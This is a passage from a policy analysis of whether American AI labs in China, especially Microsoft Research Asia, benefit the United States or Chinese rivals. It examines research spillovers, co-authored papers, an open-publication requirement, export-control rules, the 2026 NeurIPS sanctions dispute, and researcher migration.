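The argument about revenue applies much better to Apple, whose phones have 22 percent of the Chinese market, than to Microsoft, which makes only about 1.5 percent of its sales there. In 2023 Microsoft spent about 13 percent of its revenue on research and development. If its Chinese sales contributed at the same rate, they paid for roughly $400 million of a $27 billion budget. That money funds a lot of research, but Microsoft could easily replace it. Closing the lab also wouldn't end those sales, unless Chinese officials see the lab as one of the conditions for doing business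 in the country.

Balbontin also examined 173 listed American companies and found that those with a larger share of their sales in China tend to spend more of their revenue on research. The correlation is moderate, and it doesn't show that Chinese sales pay for the research. Chip companies alone might account for much of the correlation, because they have to spend heavily on research in any case and sell many of their chips to electronics manufacturers in China.

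Balbontin's idea of China as a "listening post" is more relevant to labs. A company with staff there can learn what customers want and what competitors are doing, and send this knowledge home. His examples are Caterpillar, which opened a research centre in China partly to be closer to its customers, and Ford, which planned a new digital cabin in response to Chinese drivers.

Ford could have learned the same thing from a good sales office, but an AI lab would need to learn what rival researchers are trying, what has failed and who is worth hiring. Balbontin lists ways a company can pick up such knowledge, including joint research with local universities and staff exchanges with headquarters. But he takes the list from research on Chinese companies that invest abroad, and he gives no example of an American AI lab that learned something valuable in China.

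Li's *The Role of R&D Offshoring in Knowledge Diffusion* provides better evidence, from interviews in 2016 with people at eleven organisations in five Chinese cities. An employee of a foreign research centre told Li about a former classmate who ran an important project at a Chinese rival. The two talked often, within the limits of their companies' policies. An adviser to a Chinese start-up said of a large American software company with a lab three blocks away, "They know what we are doing." Foreign labs in China seem to learn about local companies' work, though the classmate at the Chinese rival was presumably learning something too.

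Balbontin also argues that American technology makes Chinese firms dependent on it. Nvidia, for example, supports Baidu's toolkit for building AI models, which has more than 23 million developers, and this gives those developers a reason to keep using Nvidia's chips. This is an argument for selling products in China, but a lab that mostly publishes papers creates much less dependence. Balbontin speaks well of AI labs as a way to reach Chinese talent, but he also wants Washington to keep restricting a narrow set of advanced technologies, and he doesn't say how much AI research that set should include.

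### What Chinese firms learn from foreign research centres

Microsoft opened its lab in Zhongguancun, a part of Beijing often called China's Silicon Valley. *Do Multinationals' R&D Activities Stimulate Indigenous Entrepreneurship?* (Cai, Todo and Zhou, 2007) tested whether more Chinese firms entered an industry when foreign companies did more research in it, using data from the science park there between 1998 and 2003. The park had more than 12,000 firms by the end of that period, about one in eight of them foreign. Because a boom could attract both Chinese firms and foreign research, the paper used a statistical method that draws on each industry's earlier figures to isolate the effect of the research.

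One study attributed 31 percent of the new Chinese entrants to foreign companies' research. Foreign companies' production had no such effect, and neither did research by Chinese firms. A manager at one multinational explained that local engineers arrived with fairly little knowledge, learned in the company's laboratory and tended to leave after about three years, either for another multinational or to start a firm.

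This study is the most relevant to these labs because it covers their district in the years when Microsoft's lab was new. It supports the critics' view that foreign research centres train future competitors. But it counts new firms of all kinds, few of which can have worked on AI. Chinese engineers also had more to learn from American labs in 2000 than in 2026, since foreign companies in the park were about 40 percent more productive than Chinese ones during the study period.

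Li found nearly the opposite in patent citations. He took American patents for inventions that multinationals had made outside China, and paired each with a similar patent from an organisation that did no research in China. He then compared how often Chinese organisations cited the two patents before and after the multinational began doing research in China. Chinese citations of the multinationals' patents fell afterwards by about 46 percent relative to the comparison group.

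Li's interviews suggest that Chinese firms became more cautious about using a foreign company's technology when that company had engineers nearby who could recognise it. The start-up three blocks from the American lab removed a machine-learning algorithm that the American company had partly patented, and wrote its own. If this is common, a lab in China protects its owner's inventions.

The finding is fragile, however. Chinese organisations made fewer than one in a thousand of the citations in the sample, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance when the time periods were slightly different. Patents are also a poor guide to AI, where ideas spread mostly through papers, code and people. A Chinese company can avoid Microsoft's patents and still hire its researchers. Li himself points out that firms which have to invent more themselves may eventually become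 stronger competitors.

Studies of foreign investment as a whole report larger effects. In *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?*, Ma and Zhang (2024) combined patent records from 2000 to 2015 with a model of manufacturing in 62 countries to estimate that China would own 27 percent fewer technological ideas if multinationals had not operated there. A 2025 version estimates 30 percent. ITIF (2024) publicised an estimate of 36 percent from an earlier draft, which fits badly with ITIF's later argument for staying.

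Most of this effect comes from China's practice of making foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market, which has little to do with a research lab that Microsoft runs for itself. The knowledge that leaks to Chinese firms working on similar technology is more relevant. In the model, those firms would have produced about 11 percent fewer ideas of their own without it. But this is the combined effect of all foreign manufacturers in China, and a single lab's share must be tiny unless its people are exceptionally influential, as those at Microsoft Research Asia may have been.

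American inventions can also reach Chinese firms without a lab in China. *The local technology spillovers of multinational firms* examines Chinese firms in the same counties as American companies' manufacturing subsidiaries. It uses American research tax credits to isolate increases in the parent companies' inventions, and finds that nearby Chinese firms became more productive when the parents invented more. If a company closed its lab in China but kept its factories, its inventions could still reach Chinese firms this way.

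Estimates of this kind depend heavily on method. Hale and Long (2007), in *Is There Evidence of FDI Spillover on Chinese Firms' Productivity and Innovation?*, ran more than 2,500 versions of the analysis on data about Chinese firms. They concluded that the evidence was mixed, and that many positive results came from lumping data together or from ignoring that foreign investors choose where to invest.

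The Chinese government wants more foreign research centres. Invest in China's *China ramps up efforts to woo global R&D centers* quotes a commerce ministry spokesman calling them "an integral part of China's innovation ecosystem". Beijing evidently expects to gain from them, though perhaps as much through jobs and investment as through technology.

### Papers with authors in both countries

Defenders of the labs often say that American and Chinese scientists do better work together. The main evidence is *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, November 2024). They analysed more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and assigned each one to the country where its last author, usually the head of the lab, worked. They then matched papers that had a co-author in the other country with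 papers that did not, by publication year, team size and the last author's institution.

Joint papers made up only about 6 percent of each country's output in 2018, but other researchers cited them more. AlShebli and colleagues give yearly numbers in a 2023 version of the study. American-led papers from 2018 with a Chinese co-author averaged 16.3 citations in their first two years, 57 percent more than the 10.4 for the matched papers. For Chinese-led papers with an American co-author, the difference was 45 percent. The Chinese side had benefited since at least 2005, but the American side showed no clear gain until 2015.

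The advantage remained when the researchers compared papers with the same last author and when they counted citations over five years. Joint papers also got into the five leading AI conferences more often, and reviewers there do not see the authors' names, so prestige alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. It could still arise because scientists save their best ideas for colleagues abroad, or because the strongest researchers are the ones with foreign contacts.

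Joint papers may also simply have readers in both countries. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao and Gu, 2022) found that among papers at NeurIPS, one of those five conferences, American and Chinese institutions cited each other's work much less than work from their own region. A Chinese co-author might therefore bring an American paper readers in China without making it any better. AlShebli and colleagues tested for national favouritism by leaving out citations from the lead author's own country, but for an American-led paper this still counts citations from China, the ones a Chinese co-author would attract.

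These results are only loosely connected to corporate labs. ResNet would not count as a joint paper, because its four authors worked in the same lab in Beijing. The data also end in 2021, before large language models took over much of the field.

AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose from a break with China. American scientists wrote their most cited papers with Chinese partners, while Chinese scientists' papers with several other countries, including Britain and Canada, were cited more than their papers with Americans. AlShebli and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* reports a similar imbalance for science as a whole between 2010 and 2019. Without their joint papers with China, other countries would lose a larger share of their output than China would. This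 is partly because China publishes so much that each joint paper is a smaller share of its total.

### Could Americans learn as much by reading?

If Chinese researchers publish their best work, American companies might not need a lab in Beijing to learn from it. Facebook and DeepMind used ResNet without owning the lab that produced it. American engineers can now also download, run and examine Chinese open-weight models, and learn more than they would from most papers.

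There is also much more Chinese AI research to read than there was in 2015. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China's share of highly cited AI papers is now well above its share of all AI papers, while for the United States and Europe it is slightly below. Some of those citations reflect the size of China's own research community, so they do not prove that its papers are better.

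Chinese researchers can read American papers just as easily, so the argument also weakens the case for closure. In *AI's Regulatory Future*, Welch and Schneider (2023) quote a line from their interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: leading-edge results "live on the internet for everyone in the world to access". If that is true of everything important, an American lab in Beijing gives neither country much that it could not get online.

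But people do not read everything available to them. Zhao and Gu found their divide at a single conference, where American researchers could easily have looked at the Chinese papers. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) likewise finds that American AI papers get more than half their citations from abroad, and Chinese ones half or less. Colleagues in Beijing who follow the local work and can say which papers matter would be useful to an American company, although it could also pay a few analysts in Seattle to do some of this.

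Access may also become harder. The Wire China reports that in March 2026 the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS announced it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions and trade restrictions. Chinese scientists can still post such papers elsewhere, but American researchers would be less likely to come across them.

Papers also leave out much of what a research team knows. They seldom describe the failed experiments or the small adjustments that made a training run work, and they come out months after the decisions that would most interest a competitor. Researchers call this know-how, which people pass on by working together, tacit knowledge. Open-weight models don't supply it either, because the finished parameters don't show which data and methods the developers tried and dropped. This is the best reason to think that people can learn things by working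 in a lab that they could not learn by reading.

How much of this knowledge gets back to the United States is unclear. Li found that multinationals' Chinese subsidiaries cited the company's foreign patents far more than similar patents from elsewhere, so knowledge moved from the rest of the company to China. He did not measure how much moved the other way. Microsoft's own restrictions, such as keeping its researchers in China off the early GPT-4 teams, reduce the flow of knowledge to China, but they also give those researchers fewer chances to tell colleagues in Redmond what they have learned.

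## Would an open-publication requirement limit the harm?

An open-publication requirement would limit an American lab in China to research whose results it will publish for everyone. Chinese companies and the Chinese army can read whatever American scientists publish, wherever those scientists work. Supporters therefore argue that a Beijing lab that publishes everything it finds gives China nothing it could not have read if the same people had written the same papers in Seattle. They add that Americans can read the papers too, and so gain the work of scientists who would not have moved to the United States.

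People who make this argument compare the Beijing lab with an identical lab elsewhere, while many critics compare it with having no lab. If the research would not otherwise have happened, each paper gives China something new, but it gives everyone else the same thing.

### Who has proposed it

No American law requires labs in China to publish, and there seems to be no bill or regulation that would. The idea comes mostly from people who defend the labs by pointing to their openness. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did this in a 2019 interview (BBC News, *Blocking research with China would 'hurt', Microsoft boss says*). He argued that a lot of AI research happens in the open, that the world benefits from this, and that barriers might "hurt more" than they helped. But he did not offer to make publication a condition of keeping the lab.

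The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has come closer to a written policy. In *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), an MIT committee defends open research, which it defines as research for publication. It combines this with a ban on joint research with China's defence universities, its military research institutes and the defence laboratories inside its civilian universities. A company could adopt both rules, but it would give up more than a university because it has products and trade secrets to protect.

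Senator Hawley's bill would ban exporting AI technology to China. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) interprets the ban as covering code that an American researcher posts online and a Chinese organisation then downloads. If that interpretation is right, no lab could obey both the bill and an open-publication requirement.

### The exemption for fundamental research

The legal idea behind the proposal dates from the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and judged open scientific communication to be a minor route among many. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, made it federal policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If a project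 was too sensitive for that, the agency funding it was supposed to classify it, preferably before awarding the money. The directive covers only federally funded research, so it does not protect a lab that Microsoft funds itself.

Corson's finding may not hold for China. Lester and colleagues, writing as an MIT committee, believe that the Chinese government has systematically used American universities to catch up in fields where it lagged, and that it obtained most of the knowledge openly, through classrooms, publications and joint research. They still think the United States would lose more than it gained from broad restrictions. The committee's admission about the open channels is more credible because it does not help MIT, which had more than 800 graduate students from China at the time and an obvious interest in keeping them.

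The Commerce Department applies a similar principle to everyone, including companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts such results from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The exemption has limits that matter to a corporate lab:

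- It ends if the company decides to keep the results to itself, and returns if the company later lifts that restriction.
- The company may review a paper to protect its patents, but only if this causes no more than a temporary delay.
- A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information it gave the researchers, but it may not hold back the findings themselves.
- The exemption covers what comes out of the research and not what goes in. Microsoft could not send a controlled chip design to Beijing just because the team there planned to publish a paper.

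The closest official text to the proposed requirement is an older version of the rule. Its separate clause on corporate research applied only where a company's scientists were free to publish "without restriction or delay based on proprietary concerns" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). Commerce replaced this wording in 2016. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it also made no difference where researchers had done their work, but an employer's limits on publication did matter.

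These rules encourage publication but don't require it, and for AI the incentive is small. Most AI methods are not on the control list, so a lab usually loses nothing by keeping a discovery secret. The proposed requirement would make publication mandatory, rather than just a condition for an exemption.

A publication requirement would also make it easier for the lab to claim the exemption, and so to share unfinished work with organisations on the Entity List, which the requirement's supporters may not want. For example, the intern in the plant-disease project comes from the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the list. The exemption probably lets the intern share the project's code with the university before the paper comes out, if the team intends to publish the code and Microsoft has not reserved a right to withhold it. Anyone drafting the requirement would need to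 add a separate rule against such sharing.

### What a paper leaves out

Suppose a team in Beijing finds a way in January to train language models with half the usual memory, and posts a paper about it in June. For five months, only the team, its interns and any friends they talk to know the method. In June everyone gets it, but the team still knows which other approaches failed, how to notice early that a training run is going wrong, and what to try next.

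The five months matter because, as Gupta and Reddie observe, well-funded AI companies now put basic research into production within days. But the lab's owner has the same head start and can pass the method to its engineers in Redmond. A deadline for posting results would shorten the head start for everyone. The ResNet team published without delay, so a short deadline seems realistic for this kind of work.

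The know-how that stays with the team is a harder problem. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the ResNet case study and was one of two researchers Welch and Schneider interviewed, argued that "machine learning is generally a highly replicable field". Anyone with basic coding skills, computing power and data can reproduce a result soon after it appears online. This was true of ResNet but is probably less true of large language models, where a single training run can take months and a team may not be able to risk many mistakes.

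People who produce a result learn how to produce the next one, even when the result itself is easy to copy. Three of the four ResNet authors took that ability to Chinese companies. An open-publication requirement would not have prevented this, since the lab had already published the work. The first channel on the MIT committee's list is the classroom, and a good research lab also teaches the people who work there.

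An open-publication requirement could affect what staff learn, but only if it also limited what the parent company showed them. A team might publish all its own results and still learn about unreleased models from colleagues in Redmond. Microsoft addressed that risk by keeping its researchers in China off the early GPT-4 teams, and a duty to publish would not replace that restriction.

How much an open-publication requirement would limit the harm also depends on what counts as publishing. As Sheehan explained in the same interview, a company can let people use a model without describing it, write a paper but withhold the full code, or release the trained model itself. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that even most open models come without the data or source code that went into them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they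 disclose about their main models. Of the five companies it counts as open developers, AI21 Labs and IBM averaged 82.5 points, more than three times the average of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta.

A strict requirement could cover code, data and records of failed experiments as well as papers. This would reduce the advantage of the people who did the work, but it would also make the work more useful to everyone else, including the users critics worry about most. A Chinese police contractor, for example, can do more with working code and a trained model than with a paper alone.

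It would also be hard to check that a lab had published everything. Researchers drop many projects because they don't work, and an inspector who finds no paper can't easily tell an abandoned project from a hidden one. The government could make the lab register its projects in advance and explain any that ended without a paper. Nothing like that exists for corporate labs now, and someone who understood the research would have to read the explanations.

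### Published research in police and military hands

Publication does not limit how readers use the results. Sheehan told BBC News that Microsoft's work in Beijing had helped the best American and European labs, but that the same advances "feed into the field of computer vision", on which China's surveillance system depends. He said this left him "scratching" his head.

Defenders can reply that the police could have used ResNet just as easily if Microsoft had developed it in Seattle. This is a good answer for any single method, since the objection is then to publishing the research at all, wherever the lab is. It is a less convincing defence of a whole research programme. A lab in Beijing might choose different problems from one in Seattle because of its partners, its data or its interns' interests, and a duty to publish would not stop it from choosing badly. Microsoft's limits on facial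 recognition are more useful for preventing that.

Officials in Washington increasingly reject openness as a sufficient safeguard. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which researchers with Pentagon funding had worked with Chinese organisations. More than 700 of them involved partners with links to China's defence research and industry, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The committee found these papers because they were public, but it still treated them as evidence of a security failure.

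The Pentagon then changed its grants for fundamental research to forbid collaboration with any organisation on a US government restricted list (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition*, 2026). The committee reported that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, announced a similar policy in July 2026. Neither policy applies to a lab funded by Microsoft, but they show that Congress would probably not accept publication as the only condition for keeping such a lab open.

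### American secrecy and Chinese open weights

The requirement would have been a small burden on an American company in 2015, when the leading labs published most of their best work. OpenAI promised at its founding that year to encourage its researchers to publish. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training methods secret. Hadrien Pouget, the other researcher Welch and Schneider interviewed, thought that companies had tolerated openness because it built their reputation and attracted talent when few of the results would sell, which changed with ChatGPT.

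Google DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer research today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Such an embargo would break a strict open-publication requirement and suspend the exemption from export controls until the six months were over.

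Some companies also want to control what outsiders publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a say over the findings of independent evaluators who test their models, because they worry about trade secrets. Safety is another reason for secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest internal models can be released. The leading companies are therefore unlikely to return soon to the open publishing habits of 2015.

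This makes the requirement more useful for American security than it would have been then. Most of what a company now wants to hide concerns its newest models, and a lab that must publish everything could not work on them. But the requirement would also have much greater drawbacks. Microsoft would have to end or move any research in Beijing that feeds its unreleased products, and its researchers there would lose the chance to work on the largest models. Some might leave for Chinese companies that can offer that chance.

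A lab can do important research without working on frontier models, meaning the largest and most expensive ones. Gupta and Reddie mention the Swin Transformer, an image-recognition design from Microsoft Research Asia that won a best-paper award at a leading conference. Smaller ideas like this can end up in frontier models later. So under the requirement, the lab would still have some value to Microsoft, and its critics would still see some harm in it.

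Leading Chinese developers have been releasing open-weight models. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. o1 worked through a problem in steps before answering, which made it much better at hard questions. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that Gupta and Reddie judge to be on a par with o1. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop R1. If so, DeepSeek gained knowledge through a product that OpenAI sold to the public, without needing an American lab in Beijing.

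Open-weight models make both sides' arguments about published research less important. A Chinese police force or army unit that wants a capable model can download one from Alibaba or DeepSeek, so another paper from Microsoft's lab adds little. Americans also have less need for a lab in Beijing to follow Chinese research when they can download the models themselves.

But the low transparency scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek suggest that know-how is still scarce. Both companies give away finished models but disclose little about the data and computing power behind them. If people who can build such models remain valuable, the objection about tacit knowledge still holds despite the spread of open weights, and it applies to Chinese labs as well as American ones. An American company might learn more from hiring someone who worked on R1 than from running R1 on its own computers.

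### The NeurIPS dispute

A lab that must publish needs venues that will accept its papers, and some of the most prestigious belong to American organisations that have to obey American sanctions. In March 2026, for example, the AI conference NeurIPS announced a ban on papers from sanctioned institutions, although it lasted only four days.

On 23 March the foundation behind NeurIPS issued a handbook linking to a government database of sanctioned organisations. The conference had previously excluded only those on the Specially Designated Nationals List, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The new database was much broader. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) lists Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected. The Wire China understood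 the policy to exclude their collaborators too.

Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional body, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do other academic work for the conference. On 27 March the organisers apologised and returned to the narrower list. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and explained that the linked tool covered far more than the foundation had to enforce.

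The foundation probably never needed the broader ban. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were legal even for sanctioned authors, though substantially rewriting their papers or writing papers with them might not be. The foundation seems to have been too cautious, which is common in this area. A computer science professor at an American university told The Wire China, "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

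During those four days, a Microsoft researcher in Beijing who had written a paper with a former colleague at Megvii might have been unable to submit it. Under an open-publication requirement, the lab would have had to publish work that the conference refused to consider. Lawmakers could avoid this conflict by counting a paper as published once it is free to read online, whether or not a conference accepts it. They would also have to say whether a lab may write papers with listed organisations.

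The Chinese reaction would be harder to plan for. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. Even after the apology, it still refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing its scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared the authorities would consider it "politically incorrect". These accounts date from before the May deadline, so they do not show how many people stayed away.

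Microsoft can post its own papers wherever it likes, but its interns and university partners in China need publications that Chinese institutions will count towards their careers. If more Chinese bodies stop recognising American conferences, the lab may have to publish more of its joint work in Chinese venues. These papers could still be open to everyone, but fewer Americans would read them.

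## Do the labs bring Chinese talent to American firms or train their rivals?

Microsoft Research Asia has brought Chinese scientists to an American company and has also trained people who left to found or run Chinese ones. People disagree about how much of each it has done, and about what these people would have done without the lab.

The career of Zhang Lei, a computer vision researcher, supports both sides. Zhang came to Microsoft's Beijing lab as an intern in 1999, joined its staff in 2001 and moved to the United States in 2013 to work on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to Leiphone's *我所知道的张磊*, a Chinese-language profile from October 2026, Zhang worked for Microsoft for twenty years in all. In 2021 Zhang took that experience back to China, joining a research institute in Shenzhen founded by Harry Shum, a former head of the lab.

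### Former staff in Chinese companies

People in the Chinese technology industry call the lab the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese AI. The original Whampoa was a military academy near Guangzhou, founded in 1924, whose graduates commanded armies on both sides of the Chinese civil war. The nickname is a compliment, and it implies that most of the field's leaders came from one school. Some of the careers behind it are these:

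- **Alibaba:** Wang Jian, a psychologist by training, joined the lab in 1999 and became its executive deputy director. Alibaba hired Wang away in 2008, and Wang founded its cloud business.
- **Baidu:** Ya-Qin Zhang, who had run the lab in its early years, was Baidu's president from 2014 to 2019.
- **ByteDance:** Wang Changhu became a director of its AI lab, then founded a video-generation company that Leiphone values at more than $2 billion.
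- **SenseTime:** Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of this facial recognition company, led a computer vision group at the lab in the 2000s.
- **Yitu:** Zhu Long, who had worked under Zhang Lei, founded this competitor of SenseTime.
- **Megvii:** Jian Sun, one of the ResNet authors, led its research.
- **DeepSeek:** The Reuters report in The Standard counts former lab staff among its senior leaders but names none of them.

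Leiphone's profile also describes how the lab trained people. In 2002 Microsoft wanted Windows to find faces in photographs, and the lab set two teams to compete for the job. One had an established expert on face recognition. Zhang, who had less than two years' experience since finishing a doctorate, led the other team of a few colleagues and interns. Existing programs marked about one false face, such as a street lamp, for every real one. Researchers usually judged these programs by how many real faces they found, but Zhang thought users would care more about the false ones. The team changed how it scored its program and rewrote the code. Within three months false alarms had fallen to 1 percent, and the program went into Windows.

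This account is admiring and relies on the participants' memories, but it is a good example of tacit knowledge. The interns learned how to choose a measure of success that suits a product, which they could hardly have learned from a paper on face detection. Zhu later sold face recognition for a living.

Other claims about the lab's influence are weaker. One of Zhang's interns was Colin Huang, who founded the online shopping company Pinduoduo in 2015. By then Huang had earned a master's degree in the United States and worked at Google, so a student internship thirteen years earlier probably contributed very little to Pinduoduo's success. Leiphone still counts him among the people who made the lab's alumni so important to Chinese technology.

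A list of famous alumni doesn't show how much the lab contributed to their success, because it hired some of the best students in China, many of whom would have done well anywhere. Such lists also leave out former staff who went to American companies or had ordinary careers. Judging whether the lab has done more for American firms or for their rivals would require a count of all former staff and interns by destination, with the number of years each had worked for Microsoft. Even that would not show what they would have done without the lab.

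In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China can evidently now train strong researchers at home, which weakens the case that closing an American lab would deprive it of talent. But the figures don't rule out a contribution from foreign labs in China, since someone can intern at Microsoft's Beijing lab without leaving the country.

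### People whom American companies gained

The argument for recruitment is that a lab in Beijing lets an American company employ people who stay in China and may also help some of them leave. ITIF emphasises the second benefit, calling American investments an "offramp" for the best Chinese talent. In its report, Balbontin expects this to happen directly, when companies transfer staff, and indirectly, when a lab improves the company's reputation among Chinese graduates.

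Balbontin does not estimate how many people have left this way. The same report notes that Silicon Valley is losing its appeal because China now offers good careers, and concludes that this gives American companies more reason to be in China. That is a fair argument for employing people there, but it also means that fewer of them will want to leave.

A few careers show that the labs have brought Chinese talent to American firms. Harry Shum rose from head of the Beijing lab to executive vice president of Microsoft, which Leiphone describes as the highest post anyone of Chinese descent has held there. Zhang Lei was one of the first people Shum called when taking on the job of improving Bing in 2013. Zhang spent a year and a half on Bing and built a system that could recognise 200,000 celebrities. Kaiming He's move to Facebook is another example, though it was a loss for Microsoft. Like the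 list of Chinese executives, these examples are weak evidence because people remember them for their success.

There is better evidence that companies put labs abroad to reach people they cannot bring home. Heston and Zwetsloot found that talent was the main reason for such labs. A Microsoft Research representative told them that some of its recruits in China and India were "the exact same people" it would normally hire in Redmond, Boston or New York, but they could not get American visas. IBM said that 58 percent of the AI researchers in its American labs came from other countries.

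Technology companies have an interest in saying this, because they want Washington to issue more visas. They also don't all agree. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, thought Canada organised immigration better than the United States but denied that this influenced the company's decision to open a lab in Montreal.

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), the economist Britta Glennon used company data to test the effect of visas. The annual cap on the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year. Glennon compared multinationals that had relied heavily on the visa with others that had not, before and after the cut. This comparison alone could be misleading, because a fast-growing company might want more visas and also hire more people abroad. Glennon therefore also used years in which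 the government distributed visas by lottery, so that companies lost applicants by chance.

Companies that couldn't get visas for workers hired more people at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in Canada, India and China. They added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies added about 0.9. Microsoft resembles the most international companies, so visa limits have probably moved a good deal of its hiring abroad. However, the study covers skilled jobs of all kinds, most of them unrelated to AI research.

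This finding supports a lab in China only as a second-best solution. If a scientist would have moved to Seattle with a visa, the US government could issue one and have the same work done in America. The scientist would also be less likely to work for a Chinese employer next. More visas would not make foreign labs unnecessary, because some people do not want to move. Heston and Zwetsloot expect that American companies would open fewer AI labs abroad under a more generous visa policy, but would keep some.

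### Do Chinese researchers stay in America?

Moving Chinese researchers to America is of limited use if they soon return. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang checked how many had stayed, using an older sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

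Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, 40 are professors and six are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees work at seven large firms, including Microsoft. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to America for their doctorates have stayed, so the political tension since 2018 seems to have changed little for this group. The sample is small, so chance could put the true share of stayers anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, which is still high.

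The ten who went back are few but influential. Two took leading roles at large technology companies, five became professors at top universities and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that many American start-ups now build on. Yang trained at an American university, so closing corporate labs in Beijing would not end the problem critics describe.

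Sheehan and Zhuang's result applies to people who had already reached America, so it is not direct evidence about the staff of a lab in Beijing, who may have turned down offers from abroad. It does suggest that a transfer to the United States would often be permanent, at least for people who want to go.

The number of Chinese researchers who want to move to America may be falling. In 2019, 56 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China were at American institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. Between 2019 and 2022, people of Chinese origin rose from 29 percent to almost half of all sampled authors. The share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent over the same period, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. The later survey reports that more Chinese graduates stayed in China, but gives no exact figure.

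The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017. That figure includes people from countries other than China, and it doesn't separate those who could not get in from those who preferred to be elsewhere.

If top researchers increasingly stay in China, a lab there gives an American company access to more of them than it once did. But it is also less likely to bring them to America, and those who leave the lab will more often join a Chinese company.

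### Why senior engineers leave Microsoft

In the mid-2010s about 17 percent of Microsoft's staff in China left each year. Alain Crozier, who ran the company's China business until 2021, told Reuters that Microsoft later cut this to below 10 percent, as The Standard reports. Crozier credited new lines of business, such as serving ByteDance, and the chance for staff to work abroad.

Those rates cover Microsoft's whole Chinese workforce, and the lab's own rate may differ. If a lab of 200 people matched the company's average, 34 would leave each year at the higher rate, and half of any group of recruits would be gone in under four years. At 10 percent, 20 would leave each year, so if the lab replaced them, 200 people would still enter the job market over a decade, as many as it employs at any one time. These figures exclude interns, and several of the best-known alumni were interns.

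The improvement also predates the American chip controls of October 2022. Reuters reports that political pressure has since made it harder for Microsoft to keep people, but gives no newer rate. After the company offered to move engineers abroad in 2024, many senior ones left for Chinese universities and technology companies instead. Two people told Reuters that they could do top-level research there and stay near their families.

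Sheehan and Zhuang add that Chinese researchers can now work at the forefront of AI without moving across the world or using a second language, which few could do ten years ago.

The limits on chips and models at Microsoft's Chinese sites make Chinese rivals more attractive to its employees. Someone who wants to train large language models may have better prospects at Alibaba or DeepSeek, despite the shortage of American chips in China. The limits reduce what employees can learn from Microsoft and take to a rival, but they also give employees another reason to leave.

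Defenders of the lab could answer that someone who leaves after years of restricted work takes less valuable knowledge with them. That is probably true of knowledge about Microsoft's unreleased models, but it is less true of general research skill, which Zhang Lei's interns acquired while working on a fairly narrow problem.

### China's travel curbs

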